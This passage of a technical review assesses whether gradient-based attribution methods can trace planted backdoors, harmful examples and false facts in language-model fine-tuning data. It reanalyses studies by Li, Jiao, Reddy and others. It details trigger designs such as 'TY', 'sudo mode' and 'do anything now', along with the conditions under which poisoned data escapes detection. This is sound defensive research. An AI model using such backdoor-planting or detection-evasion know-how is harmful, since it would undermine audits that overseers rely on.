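*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes the same point about real networks, which it describes as relying on the most informative patterns because their memory is limited. Removing one example may barely change the prediction even on that example. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how influence spreads over copies. For records without near-duplicates in the training set, the most influential training example had on average 9.1 times the influence of the next. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3.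 Yet the combined effect of the copies was larger, as the model reproduced records with near-duplicates more closely, with a mean text-overlap score of 0.363 against 0.070.

Effects this small are also very hard to measure. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. Measuring an effect 600 times smaller with the same relative accuracy would therefore take about 360,000 times as many training runs.

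Removing a fair number of poisoned examples at once may not weaken the attack. In the conditional backdoor experiment by Li and colleagues, some methods ranked only 20% to 24% of the 500 poisoned examples in their top 500. Removing these top 500 examples and retraining left the attack working on about 80% of triggered questions, as before. Removing all 500 poisoned examples cut this to 5%.

Redundancy also makes error signals shrink faster. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related poisoned examples can lower one another's losses, since a training step on one also helps the model fit the rest. Each example then has a smaller gradient than it would have had alone, so even a plain dot product, which gives every copy full credit, is computed from smaller values.

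In experiments by Yu and colleagues without distractors, recall of the right documents fell as the number of documents teaching the same fact rose from 1 to 50. TRAK's recall dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45, while chance stayed at 0.02. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to token dilution. But both methods also correct for curvature, which lowers the scores of near-copies, so part of the drop may come from estimating the leave-one-out effect correctly.

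## Tests on fine-tuning sets with planted poison

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li et al., ICLR, April 2026) provides the main evidence that gradient-based attribution barely beats chance at finding poison that resembles clean data. Li and colleagues planted three kinds of poison in fine-tuning sets, including a backdoor. Influence functions, DataInf, TracIn and LESS all did badly on the backdoor, but each did much better on at least one of the other two kinds.

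### The "TY" backdoor

This backdoor puts an insult in the response when the instruction contains the trigger "TY". Li and colleagues used new instructions containing the trigger as queries. For each query, they ranked all 5,000 training examples and measured how many of the 250 poisoned ones came near the top. The table gives the average AUPRC, which would be about 0.05 for a random ranking.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
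|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| DataInf | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| TracIn | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| LESS | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.048 |

LESS on Qwen2.5-7B had the best result, at about twice chance. On average, 2.4 of its first ten examples were poisoned, compared with 0.5 in a random ranking. The advantage shrank quickly further down the list. About 19 of the first 250 examples were poisoned, while a random ranking would have about 12 or 13.

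On Llama-3-8B, all four methods scored slightly below chance. Influence functions and DataInf averaged only 0.07 poisoned examples in the top ten, so they seem to have ranked certain clean examples higher. Two other methods that compress gradients, RapidIn and LoGra, scored between 0.042 and 0.053 on the three models. Normalising each layer's gradient in TracIn raised its AUPRC to 0.080 on Llama-2-7B and 0.078 on Qwen2.5-7B, but did not raise it on Llama-3-8B.

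The models processed the poisoned examples differently from the clean ones. Li and colleagues' own method, which compares hidden activations and the gradients with respect to them, identified the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 1.000 on all three models.

The test may understate how well gradient-based methods can perform, for two reasons. It ranked examples for one query at a time, which loses the benefit of averaging scores over many queries. Li and colleagues also took their settings for influence functions from DataInf's published code and didn't specify which approximation of the inverse Hessian they used, so the result can't show how a more accurate inverse would have performed.

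### Harmful examples and false facts

For the harmful-data test, Li and colleagues mixed 4,750 clean Alpaca examples with 250 dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. For each false-fact test, they mixed 900 clean examples with 100 that all contained the same error. In one set, the answers replaced silver with sodium and its symbol, "Na". In the other, they replaced Canada with Korea. The table gives the AUPRC on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in that order.

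| Method | Harmful examples (chance 0.05) | Silver to sodium (chance 0.10) | Canada to Korea (chance 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.086, 0.116, 0.222 | 0.518, 0.656, 0.619 | 0.414, 0.636, 0.460 |
| DataInf | 0.020, 0.053, 0.140 | 0.427, 0.579, 0.517 | 0.337, 0.568, 0.395 |
| TracIn | 0.117, 0.261, 0.172 | 0.550, 0.702, 0.626 | 0.542, 0.736, 0.540 |
| LESS | 0.591, 0.728, 0.642 | 0.250, 0.330, 0.305 | 0.391, 0.415, 0.506 |

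LESS was by far the best of the four on harmful examples and the worst on the silver error. The other three methods did much better on false facts than on harmful examples. Response length may explain much of this, because dot products favour short responses, and the false answers are single sentences while the harmful ones tend to be long.

These AUPRC figures make the rankings look better than they were. On Llama-2-7B, 90% of the first ten examples that LESS chose were harmful, but only 24% of the first 250 were. The set contains 250 harmful examples, so LESS put 60 of them in the first 250 places and missed the other 190. An area over those places could not exceed 0.24 if it counted the missed examples. The reported 0.591 therefore apparently averages precision only over the 60 that LESS found. If the other 190 were scattered at random through the rest of the list, the ordinary AUPRC would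 be roughly 0.2.

Influence functions likewise placed only 35 to 43 of the 100 sodium examples in the first 100, and LESS placed 18 to 23. An auditor could discover from such a ranking that something is wrong, since a few clear examples are enough, but removing the poison would require a much more complete list.

The harmful-data figures also have an unexplained inconsistency. Li and colleagues report a precision at 100 of 0.425 for LESS on Llama-2-7B in their main results, but 0.851 in a comparison of running costs, for what appears to be the same task, model and method. In the running-cost comparison, the precision of LESS fell to 0.380 on Llama-2-70B, and to 0.283 on Llama-2-7B when fine-tuning changed every parameter.

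### Did similarity cause the failure?

Li and colleagues attribute the backdoor result to clean and poisoned examples being "highly similar". This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate similarity as the cause.

Li and colleagues compared tasks that differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clean examples. To isolate it, they could have kept the 250 poisoned examples and changed only the clean ones, for instance by using clean examples from a different collection or by adding a clean twin for each poisoned example. They also used only one trigger, one insult and one share of poison. The poisoned examples replaced their clean originals, so the set contains no matched pairs by design.

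| | Backdoor | Harmful examples | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 250 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Subject of the poison | Same range as clean data | Dangerous requests | Silver or Canada |
| Planted part of the response | A short insult | The whole response | One name or symbol |
| Planted behaviour on test questions | 99.2% to 99.5% | 99.2% to 100% | 77.9% to 87.3% |

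The insult takes up only a few tokens in an otherwise ordinary answer, so averaging over the response may dilute its gradient. The models also learned the insult almost perfectly, which should shrink its error signal. Either effect could cause poor rankings even if the clean examples were about a different topic.

The harmful-data results support this doubt, because they show that poison unlike the clean data can be just as hard for a gradient-based method to find. Dangerous requests have little in common with ordinary Alpaca instructions, yet DataInf did worse on them than on the backdoor with two of the three models. On Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful examples in its top 50 results was zero to three decimal places for every query.

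### Adding examples that look like the answer

Yu and colleagues varied the look-alikes separately in their benchmark of invented functions, fine-tuning models with and without distractors worded like the test questions. Adding distractors cut TRAK's recall to almost zero no matter how many documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, recall fell from about 0.9. EK-FAC's recall also fell.

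Adding as many distractors as real documents doubles the training set, but the larger size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because changing the number of facts affected attribution less. Look-alikes can therefore ruin an otherwise good ranking. The other gradient-based methods had a recall below 0.35 even without distractors, so look-alikes can't be the only problem. The distractors resemble the query rather than the documents the method has to find, so they test a slightly different kind of similarity from the one Li and colleagues had in mind.

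Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with harmful data in *DATE-LM*. Their benchmark hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each training set takes its unsafe examples from one of three collections, ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench. A second version of each set adds between 66 and 121 examples that resemble the unsafe ones in subject and style but have safe answers, such as refusals of harmful requests.

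Jiao and colleagues used 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples as queries and averaged each training example's scores over them. They left out DataInf and EK-FAC on the largest model because of the methods' computational demands. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three collections, before and after adding the safety-aligned examples. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.008.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
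|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | – |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| Representation similarity | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |

Every method performed worse when the set contained look-alikes, including representation similarity, which uses no parameter gradients. The scores of specialised classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe hardly changed. The best of them, Wildguard, fell from 0.827 to 0.817.

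The results differ widely between collections, which is not visible in the averages. For LESS on Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench accounts for about nine tenths of the average drop, with the score falling from 1.000 to 0.484. On XSTest-response, LESS improved slightly, from 0.724 to 0.734, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.615 to 0.744. Adding look-alikes to the training set also changes the fine-tuned model, so they may affect the gradients as well as compete with the poisoned examples in the ranking.

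The JailbreakBench results suggest that the plain dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC did poorly on the two smaller models because they could recognise a harmful request but couldn't tell whether the response complied with it. The set has 70 unsafe and 100 safety-aligned examples, so a method that ranked all 170 at the top, but in random order, would have an AUPRC of roughly 0.41. On those two models, the three methods scored close to that, between 0.369 and 0.396.

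Cosine-based methods made this distinction better on XSTest-response. If the 66 unsafe and 121 safety-aligned examples filled the top of the ranking in random order, the score would be about 0.35. LESS and the cosine of gradients scored between 0.601 and 0.772 on the three models, while methods based on dot products scored between 0.328 and 0.398. At least in this case, gradients contained information about the response that helped separate unsafe examples from look-alikes, but the dot-product scores reflected it poorly.

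Even with look-alikes, these scores are far above chance, unlike those on the "TY" backdoor. But the tests are not directly comparable, because in the unsafe examples the whole response is harmful, and the look-alikes make up only about 1% of the set. Most of the 10,000 clean conversations are easy to rule out by their subject.

### Cosine against dot products

On average, both cosine-based methods beat the plain dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC on every model, with or without safety-aligned look-alikes, but there were exceptions in individual collections. On ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, the plain dot product scored 0.470 and the cosine of gradients scored 0.280. The dot product kept a smaller lead after Jiao and colleagues added the look-alikes.

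Jiao and colleagues also tested false facts. For each entity in a set, they replaced names in half of the training examples about it, for example changing Italy to Canada. In one altered example, the cheese caciocavallo came from Canada, and a fine-tuned model wrongly answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task was to find, among 5,473 examples, the altered ones behind each such error. The table gives the share of these altered examples in the first 50 places.

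| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |

Cosine did better here too, whereas LESS had done worse than TracIn on both of Li and colleagues' false facts. The training sets may explain the difference. Jiao and colleagues used only short factual answers, so a dot product gains little from favoring short responses. Li and colleagues placed one-sentence false answers among Alpaca responses that were often much longer.

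### A known unsafe answer or the model's own

In Jiao and colleagues' harmful-data test, each query pairs a harmful prompt with an unsafe answer from the same collection as the planted examples, rather than with the fine-tuned model's own answer. This makes the test less like a real investigation of a faulty model, where an auditor would start from the model's answer.

They tried this on Pythia-1B, using only model responses with the highest harmfulness rating. On JailbreakBench, LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002, and the other gradient-based methods fell from at least 0.999 to between 0.003 and 0.007, where chance is about 0.007. On XSTest-response, all five methods fell to 0.006, which is also chance. On ToxicChat, the five methods kept an AUPRC of about 0.1, roughly ten times chance.

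Jiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients from the model's responses. Alternatively, the high scores may have depended partly on features, such as style, that the planted examples shared with the collection's own answers. In either case, good results on the benchmark show that a method can find training data similar to known unsafe examples, but not that it can trace a model's own unsafe output back to its training data.

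### Closely matched code

Gradients performed better on similar data in an experiment with insecure code. The experiment studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws also makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient of each of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful, non-coding answers from a misaligned model.

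Similar text does not always lead to uninformative gradients. Insecure code tended to score higher than secure code on a misaligned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.865, though the AUROC was only 0.604 on a misaligned Qwen model.

Reddy and colleagues did this by compressing gradients from the last four transformer blocks and comparing them without curvature correction. The harmful answers were about subjects other than code, so the method could not succeed just by matching code with code.

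An AUROC of 0.604 would still be of little use to an auditor looking for rare poison. If scores are normally distributed and 5% of a 5,000-example set is poisoned, only about 10% of the 250 top-ranked examples would be poisoned. An AUROC of 0.865 would raise this to about 39%. The experiment had equal numbers of secure and insecure examples, which makes the task look easier.

This result is also hard to treat as attribution within a training set, because the misaligned models were trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Training changes how well a model predicts the examples it has seen, which can change their gradients. Some of the separation may therefore reflect which examples were in the training set rather than which ones caused the harmful answers.

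### The share of harmful data and the number of triggers

Li and colleagues had already found poor results in their 2024 study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with increasing numbers of benign ones, and counted how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful query was itself harmful.

A separate backdoor test used trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now", added to the end of harmful prompts. The model learned to comply when a prompt contained a trigger and to refuse otherwise. For this test, the top-ranked example counted as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

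| Method and model | Harmful 50% | Harmful 25% | Harmful 8% | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 25 | 8 | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| Dot product, Llama-2 | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| DataInf, Llama-2 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| Dot product, Mistral | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| DataInf, Mistral | 92.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 79.0 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
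| Representation similarity, Llama-2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Representation similarity, Mistral | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions get worse as harmful data become rarer and as triggers become more numerous. Part of this decline would happen to any imperfect method, because chance falls as well. On Mistral, for example, the dot product's accuracy was 1.6 times chance when half the data were harmful and 2.7 times chance when 8% were. On Llama-2, however, it fell from nearly twice chance to almost zero, which a change in the share of harmful data can't explain by itself. (The chance level at 25% assumes the 60 benign examples given with the results. The description of the experiment gives 120, which would make it 14%.)

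The study also measured coverage, the share of the 20 harmful examples that ranked in the top 20. For the dot product on Llama-2, coverage fell from 65.4% to 32.8% and then 13.4%, which was 1.3, 1.3 and 1.7 times the level expected by chance. Representation similarity also lost coverage despite its high accuracy. On Mistral, its coverage fell from 98.4% to 16.1%, at which point it still usually ranked a harmful example first but missed most of the others.

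Chance accuracy also falls in the trigger test as triggers are added, because Li and colleagues kept the categories the same size. One trigger gives two categories, with and without the trigger, while five triggers give six. Relative to chance, accuracy does not fall consistently. On Llama-2, the dot product's accuracy rose from 1.4 times chance with one trigger to 2.6 times with five.

The definition of a correct answer is also doubtful when there are several triggers. In the paper's sample data, the same prompt appears with five different triggers, and all five responses describe the same stalking program with different opening words. A training example with "do anything now" may well have helped teach the model to comply after "sudo mode", but the test counts it as an error.

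With one trigger, the top-ranked example was correct for 72% to 82% of queries, even though poisoned and clean examples can have very similar prompts. The sample data show the same prompt with and without a trigger, but the responses are entirely different. One is a refusal and the other gives detailed instructions, which probably made the gradients easier to distinguish than in the "TY" backdoor.

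A third test in the 2024 study measured how often the methods ranked a training example from the query's own category first. They did so for 94% to 99% of arithmetic queries, but for only 27% to 44% of queries about the emotion in a sentence, where chance was 20%.

### Does convergence explain the failures?

Li and colleagues suggest that the results were poor partly because influence functions assume the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, and training may not have converged to one. To test this, they tracked the accuracy of DataInf and the plain dot product during training. Both were unstable and remained poor as the loss settled, while representation similarity continued to do well.

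This shows that the methods depend on the checkpoint, but not that incomplete convergence caused the failures. If it had, accuracy should have improved as the model approached a minimum. The plain dot product also does not require the model to be at a minimum.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that late updates no longer point consistently towards a minimum. Fading error signals could also be the cause, since the model may have fitted the harmful examples very closely by the end of training. The mixed-data experiments allowed up to 50 epochs on as few as 40 examples, stopping early if the validation loss kept rising.

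### Does parameter distance explain them?

Li and colleagues' most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. As evidence, they compared the original Llama-2-7B with versions fine-tuned on benign, harmful and mixed data. For each pair, they measured the straight-line distance between the models' parameters and the difference in how often the models complied with harmful requests.

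| Models compared | Difference in compliance, percentage points | Parameter distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. Li and colleagues take this to mean that parameter changes do not reflect the change in safety. But a distance leaves out direction, and the distances in the table are enough to work out the angles between the changes. For two changes of length $a$ and $b$ whose end points are a distance $c$ apart, the law of cosines gives

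$$\cos\varphi = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - c^2}{2ab}.$$

For the benign and harmful models, $a = b = 0.13$ and $c = 0.18$, so the cosine is 0.04 and the angle about 88 degrees. The two kinds of fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far in almost perpendicular directions. The angle is approximate because the distances have uncertainties of up to 0.02. Varying $c$ alone by that amount gives angles from 76 to 101 degrees, all far from the 0 degrees that would mean the same direction.

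Influence functions do use the direction of a parameter change, because they multiply the estimated change by the gradient of the behaviour measure. Movement perpendicular to that gradient has no first-order effect. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of compliance is $(0, 10)$. A benign update of $(0.13, 0)$ changes compliance by 0, while a harmful update of $(0, 0.13)$ changes it by 1.3. Both updates have the same length, and their end points are 0.18 apart, as in the table.

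Li and colleagues observed that parameters kept moving after the loss and test performance had settled. The same reply applies here, because parameters can move a long way in directions that barely affect the loss or test performance.

The mixed model's update is at about 83 degrees to both the benign and the harmful update, although the model behaves almost exactly like the harmful one. The overall angle between two parameter changes is therefore also a poor guide to whether the models behave alike. This is compatible with influence functions, because they use only the part of each change that lies along the behaviour gradient. To test this assumption, Li and colleagues would have had to multiply each parameter change by that gradient and compare the result with the actual change in behaviour.

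## Tests on matched clean and poisoned examples

The "TY" training set, on which gradient-based rankings were close to chance, contained no matched pairs. Results on closely matched examples vary widely, though matching might be expected to make the rankings worse. On a backdoor built from science questions, LESS was near chance with the usual loss and reached about twice chance at best. TracIn found most of the poison when the behaviour measure was the logit of the answer letter.

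### Four versions of one question

This is the backdoor from the mug-and-gorilla example, which Li and colleagues built in 2026 from ScienceQA, a public collection of science questions with answer choices and explanations. The four versions of that question have these answers, where A is the mug and B the gorilla:

| Heading | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Set | B, correct | B, correct |
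| Review Set | B, correct | A, wrong |

The fine-tuning set has 4,000 clean examples without the note (2,000 under each heading), 500 benign-trigger examples and 500 poisoned ones. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.10. Ranking every example with the "Review Set" heading first, in random order, would score about 0.20, because 500 of those 2,500 examples are poisoned. Ranking every example with the note first would score about 0.50, because 500 of those 1,000 are poisoned. To score much above 0.50, a method has to respond to the wrong answer or to the combination of heading and note.

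Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this set for two epochs with rank-16 LoRA, repeating the training with three random seeds. Their main queries were review-set questions with the note, paired with the planted answer. Besides response loss and the answer logit, they tried explanation loss, which averages over the explanation only, and the answer margin, the logit of the planted letter minus that of the strongest competing choice.

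The table gives the average AUPRC. Gradient similarity here means comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, without a Hessian.

| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

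With response loss, three of the four methods did slightly worse than chance, similar to their results in the "TY" test. Switching to the answer letter roughly doubled their AUPRC, but only to the score a method would reach using the heading alone. The same switch improved TracIn's ranking from partial to very good. With the answer logit, about 237 of TracIn's 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 75 for LESS with its best measure.

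Switching from response loss to the answer logit also made TracIn more stable. The standard deviation of its AUPRC over the three training runs fell from 0.223 to 0.028. With response loss, an auditor with one model might have seen a good ranking or a poor one.

Explanation loss serves as a check. The explanation comes before the answer letter and is the same whether the letter is right or wrong, so the query's gradient contains no information about which letter the model then output. Every method scored at or below chance with explanation loss.

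TracIn also ranked few benign-trigger examples highly. With the answer logit, they made up 0.1% of its top 500 examples, compared with about 10% in a random ranking. They made up 21% of the top 500 for representation similarity, which had an AUPRC of 0.492. That method evidently responded partly to the note itself, and its results varied even more between training runs than TracIn's did with response loss.

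### Changing the query

A method that traces the planted answer should give a different ranking when the query or its answer changes. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the note from the query, replacing the planted answer with the correct one, or doing both. The table again gives the AUPRC for finding poisoned examples.

| Query | Answer | TracIn, answer logit | Gradient similarity, answer logit | LESS, answer margin |
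|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | Planted | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.207 |
| With the note | Correct | 0.061 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| Without the note | Planted | 0.308 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| Without the note | Correct | 0.165 | 0.115 | 0.130 |

Li and colleagues conclude that no behaviour measure can make up for a query that doesn't match the behaviour. They describe most of the results in the lower three rows as close to random, but TracIn's AUPRC of 0.061 is not close to random. The lowest possible AUPRC for this set is 0.052, so TracIn ranked nearly all the poisoned examples at the bottom. The score should rank them there, because poisoned examples push the model away from the right answer when the note is present.

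LESS did not reverse in this way, since its AUPRC was above chance with both the planted and the correct answer. With the planted answer, 30% of the 250 examples it ranked highest were poisoned, three times the chance level, yet its AUROC was only 0.525, so the remaining poisoned examples must have ranked lower than average. Both results would make sense if poisoned examples had unusually large positive and negative scores, so that some ranked near the top whichever answer the query used.

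TracIn's score of 0.308 for the planted answer without the note is almost exactly what it would get by ranking all 500 benign-trigger examples first, followed by all 500 poisoned ones. Other orderings could give the same score, and Li and colleagues do not report which examples ranked first in this case.

### Why TracIn succeeded

TracIn and gradient similarity used the same training examples, queries and behaviour measure. The main difference is that TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. Li and colleagues do not explain why this helped so much, so the explanation that follows is inference.

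This is probably because error signals fade during training, as described above. The gap between a poisoned example and its clean twin is large at an early checkpoint but nearly vanishes once the model has learned the backdoor. If TracIn weighted each checkpoint by its learning rate, it would favour the early one, because the learning rate in this experiment decayed towards zero. A checkpoint saved halfway through training would get about half the peak weight, and one saved at the very end would get almost none.

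Results from two other models fit this explanation. The table gives the AUPRC with the answer logit for the three gradient-based methods and the share of triggered questions to which the model gave the planted answer.

| Model | Planted answers | Gradient similarity | LESS | TracIn | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.872 | 0.492 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.260 | 0.181 | 0.855 | 0.258 |
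| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.448 | 0.414 | 0.464 | 0.626 |

Llama-3.1 learned the backdoor much less well, so its error signals should have faded less by the end of training. Gradient similarity did about twice as well on it as on the other two models, and TracIn's advantage almost disappeared. The results for gradient length are consistent with this. Ranking examples by gradient length gave an AUROC of 0.657 on Llama-3.1, but 0.570 on Qwen3 and 0.591 on Gemma, so poisoned examples stood out more where the model had not yet fitted them. Three models are too few to establish the cause, and fading does not explain why TracIn did so much worse on Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 gave the planted answer only half the time, so it may not have learned to separate the poisoned examples from the benign-trigger ones. On that model, benign-trigger examples made up 19% of TracIn's top 500, nearly twice their share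 of the set.

The results for LESS are harder to explain because it can also combine checkpoints. Li and colleagues give the checkpoint interval for TracIn in their image experiments, but they don't say how many checkpoints TracIn or LESS used in the language-model tests. The results suggest that LESS used only the last checkpoint, or that earlier checkpoints did not improve its scores. Its AUPRC was within 0.08 of gradient similarity's for every model and behaviour measure, and within 0.04 of TRAK's.

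If LESS did use early checkpoints, cosine normalisation or the Adam adjustment must have cancelled their benefit. Normalisation removes the advantage a poisoned example gets from its large early gradient, although the wrong letter would still affect the gradient's direction. Computing both the dot product and the cosine at the same checkpoints would distinguish between these possibilities.

Extra checkpoints are not enough on their own, because results also depend on the behaviour measure. Li and colleagues also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 images with 20% wrong labels, using correctly labelled images as queries. With the loss as the behaviour measure, TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.349 and gradient similarity 0.401. With the logit of the correct class, TracIn rose to 0.602 and gradient similarity fell to 0.345. LiSSA also did worse with the logit (0.421) than with the loss (0.535), and did best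 with the margin (0.587). No single measure is best for every method, so a method's poor result with one measure is weak evidence of how it would do with another.

### Removing the highest-ranked examples

Li and colleagues tested whether the rankings had identified the cause of the attack by removing the first 500 examples in each and fine-tuning Qwen3-8B again.

| Examples removed | Share of all poison removed | Planted answers after retraining |
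|---|---|---|
| Random 500 | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| LESS, answer margin | 23.7% | 80.3% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn's ranking with the answer logit was good enough to remove the backdoor completely. The remaining 5% is the same as after removing all the poison, and is probably ordinary mistakes, since the model also gets about 5% of clean questions wrong. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

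The table also shows that attack success is a coarse measure of ranking quality. Removing a quarter of the poisoned examples had almost no effect, while removing three quarters worked as well as removing all of them, because the remaining 125 or so were too few to teach the backdoor. Attack success after retraining can therefore be used to tell poor rankings from good ones, but not to check whether a good ranking is perfect.

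A single retraining run can also be misleading. The 500 examples that LESS ranked highest with response loss contained only 11.3% of the poison, about as much as a random selection. After their removal, attack success averaged 62.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. This would fit two runs near 80% and one between 20% and 30%, where the model learned the backdoor poorly for some reason other than the removal. An auditor who saw only the low run might have credited LESS with finding the poison.

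### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

In another ScienceQA experiment, Li and colleagues planted errors without any trigger. They gave 500 of 5,000 examples a wrong answer letter and another 500 an explanation taken from a different question. In one example with a wrong letter, the question is whether a car key is 2 feet or 2 inches long. The explanation correctly gives 2 inches, but the response ends with the letter for 2 feet. In one with a swapped explanation, the question is which of "several", "some", "many" and "where" is unlike the others. The explanation is that water is wet, but the letter is correct.

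The best behaviour measure depended on the kind of error the method was meant to find. For wrong letters on Qwen3-8B, the answer logit and margin gave AUPRCs between 0.64 and 0.94, while explanation loss gave 0.11 to 0.13, barely above chance. For wrong explanations, gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal appeared on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

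Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS detected the wrong letters far better than the backdoor on Qwen3-8B. With the answer logit or margin, their AUPRCs were at least 0.64 for the wrong letters and at most 0.221 for the backdoor. Fading can explain this difference, but dilution cannot, because the wrong letter was a single token at the end of a long response in both experiments. Without a trigger to mark the wrong answers, the model had no rule for fitting both them and the correct ones, and one epoch of training left little chance to memorise them. Their error signals should therefore have stayed large, though this too is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not report the size of the signals.

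In the same experiment, adding the error signal and the behaviour signal raised the AUPRC of representation similarity from chance to 0.984 for wrong letters, and from about 0.10 to 0.509 for wrong explanations. The choice of layer mattered a lot. For wrong letters, the three middle and upper layers tested gave at least 0.976, while the last layer gave at most 0.557.

On the mislabelled images, adding the error signal alone raised the AUPRC of representation similarity from 0.218 to 0.337, and adding the behaviour signal as well did not raise it further. Li and colleagues did not try these additions on the conditional backdoor, where they would be most informative. If the fading explanation is right, error signals from the final model would help less there than they did with the wrong letters.

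### Secure and insecure code

The link between the training data and the behaviour was much less direct in the matched test by Reddy and colleagues, which compared insecure and secure programs with harmful, non-coding answers from misaligned models. The insecure programs tended to score higher.

Two more experiments address whether this happened only because the models had trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones. In one, Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with the original models, before any training on insecure code. In the other, they compared each model's gradients with the other model's harmful answers. The table gives the AUROC.

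| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | Original model | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The original models barely separated the two kinds of code. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the connection appears only after a model becomes misaligned. But training membership could also explain the change, because the original models had trained on neither set.

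The AUROC of 0.247 in the last row means that secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. Reversing the ranking would give 0.753, so the misaligned Qwen model's gradients did distinguish the two kinds of code, and better than the result with its own answers suggests. Which kind scored higher depended on which harmful answers served as queries. Membership in the training set can't explain that change alone, since the training set was the same in both rows. But membership could still have created the difference in the gradients, with the queries determining which kind scored higher.

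A comparison with harmless answers from the same models would help show whether the score is specific to harm. The score would not be specific to harm if insecure code also scored higher against those answers. Reddy and colleagues report no such comparison.

Among the original Qwen models, the AUROC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion. A larger model therefore does not guarantee better separation of poisoned and clean examples, and none of these scores is high enough to be much use for finding rare poisoned examples.

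### Good and bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied the same kind of misalignment with a query that does contrast harmful and harmless answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad advice, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions. Another model scored how well each answer agreed with human values. They weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question, so that answers above and below the average contributed with opposite signs. This should cancel what all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

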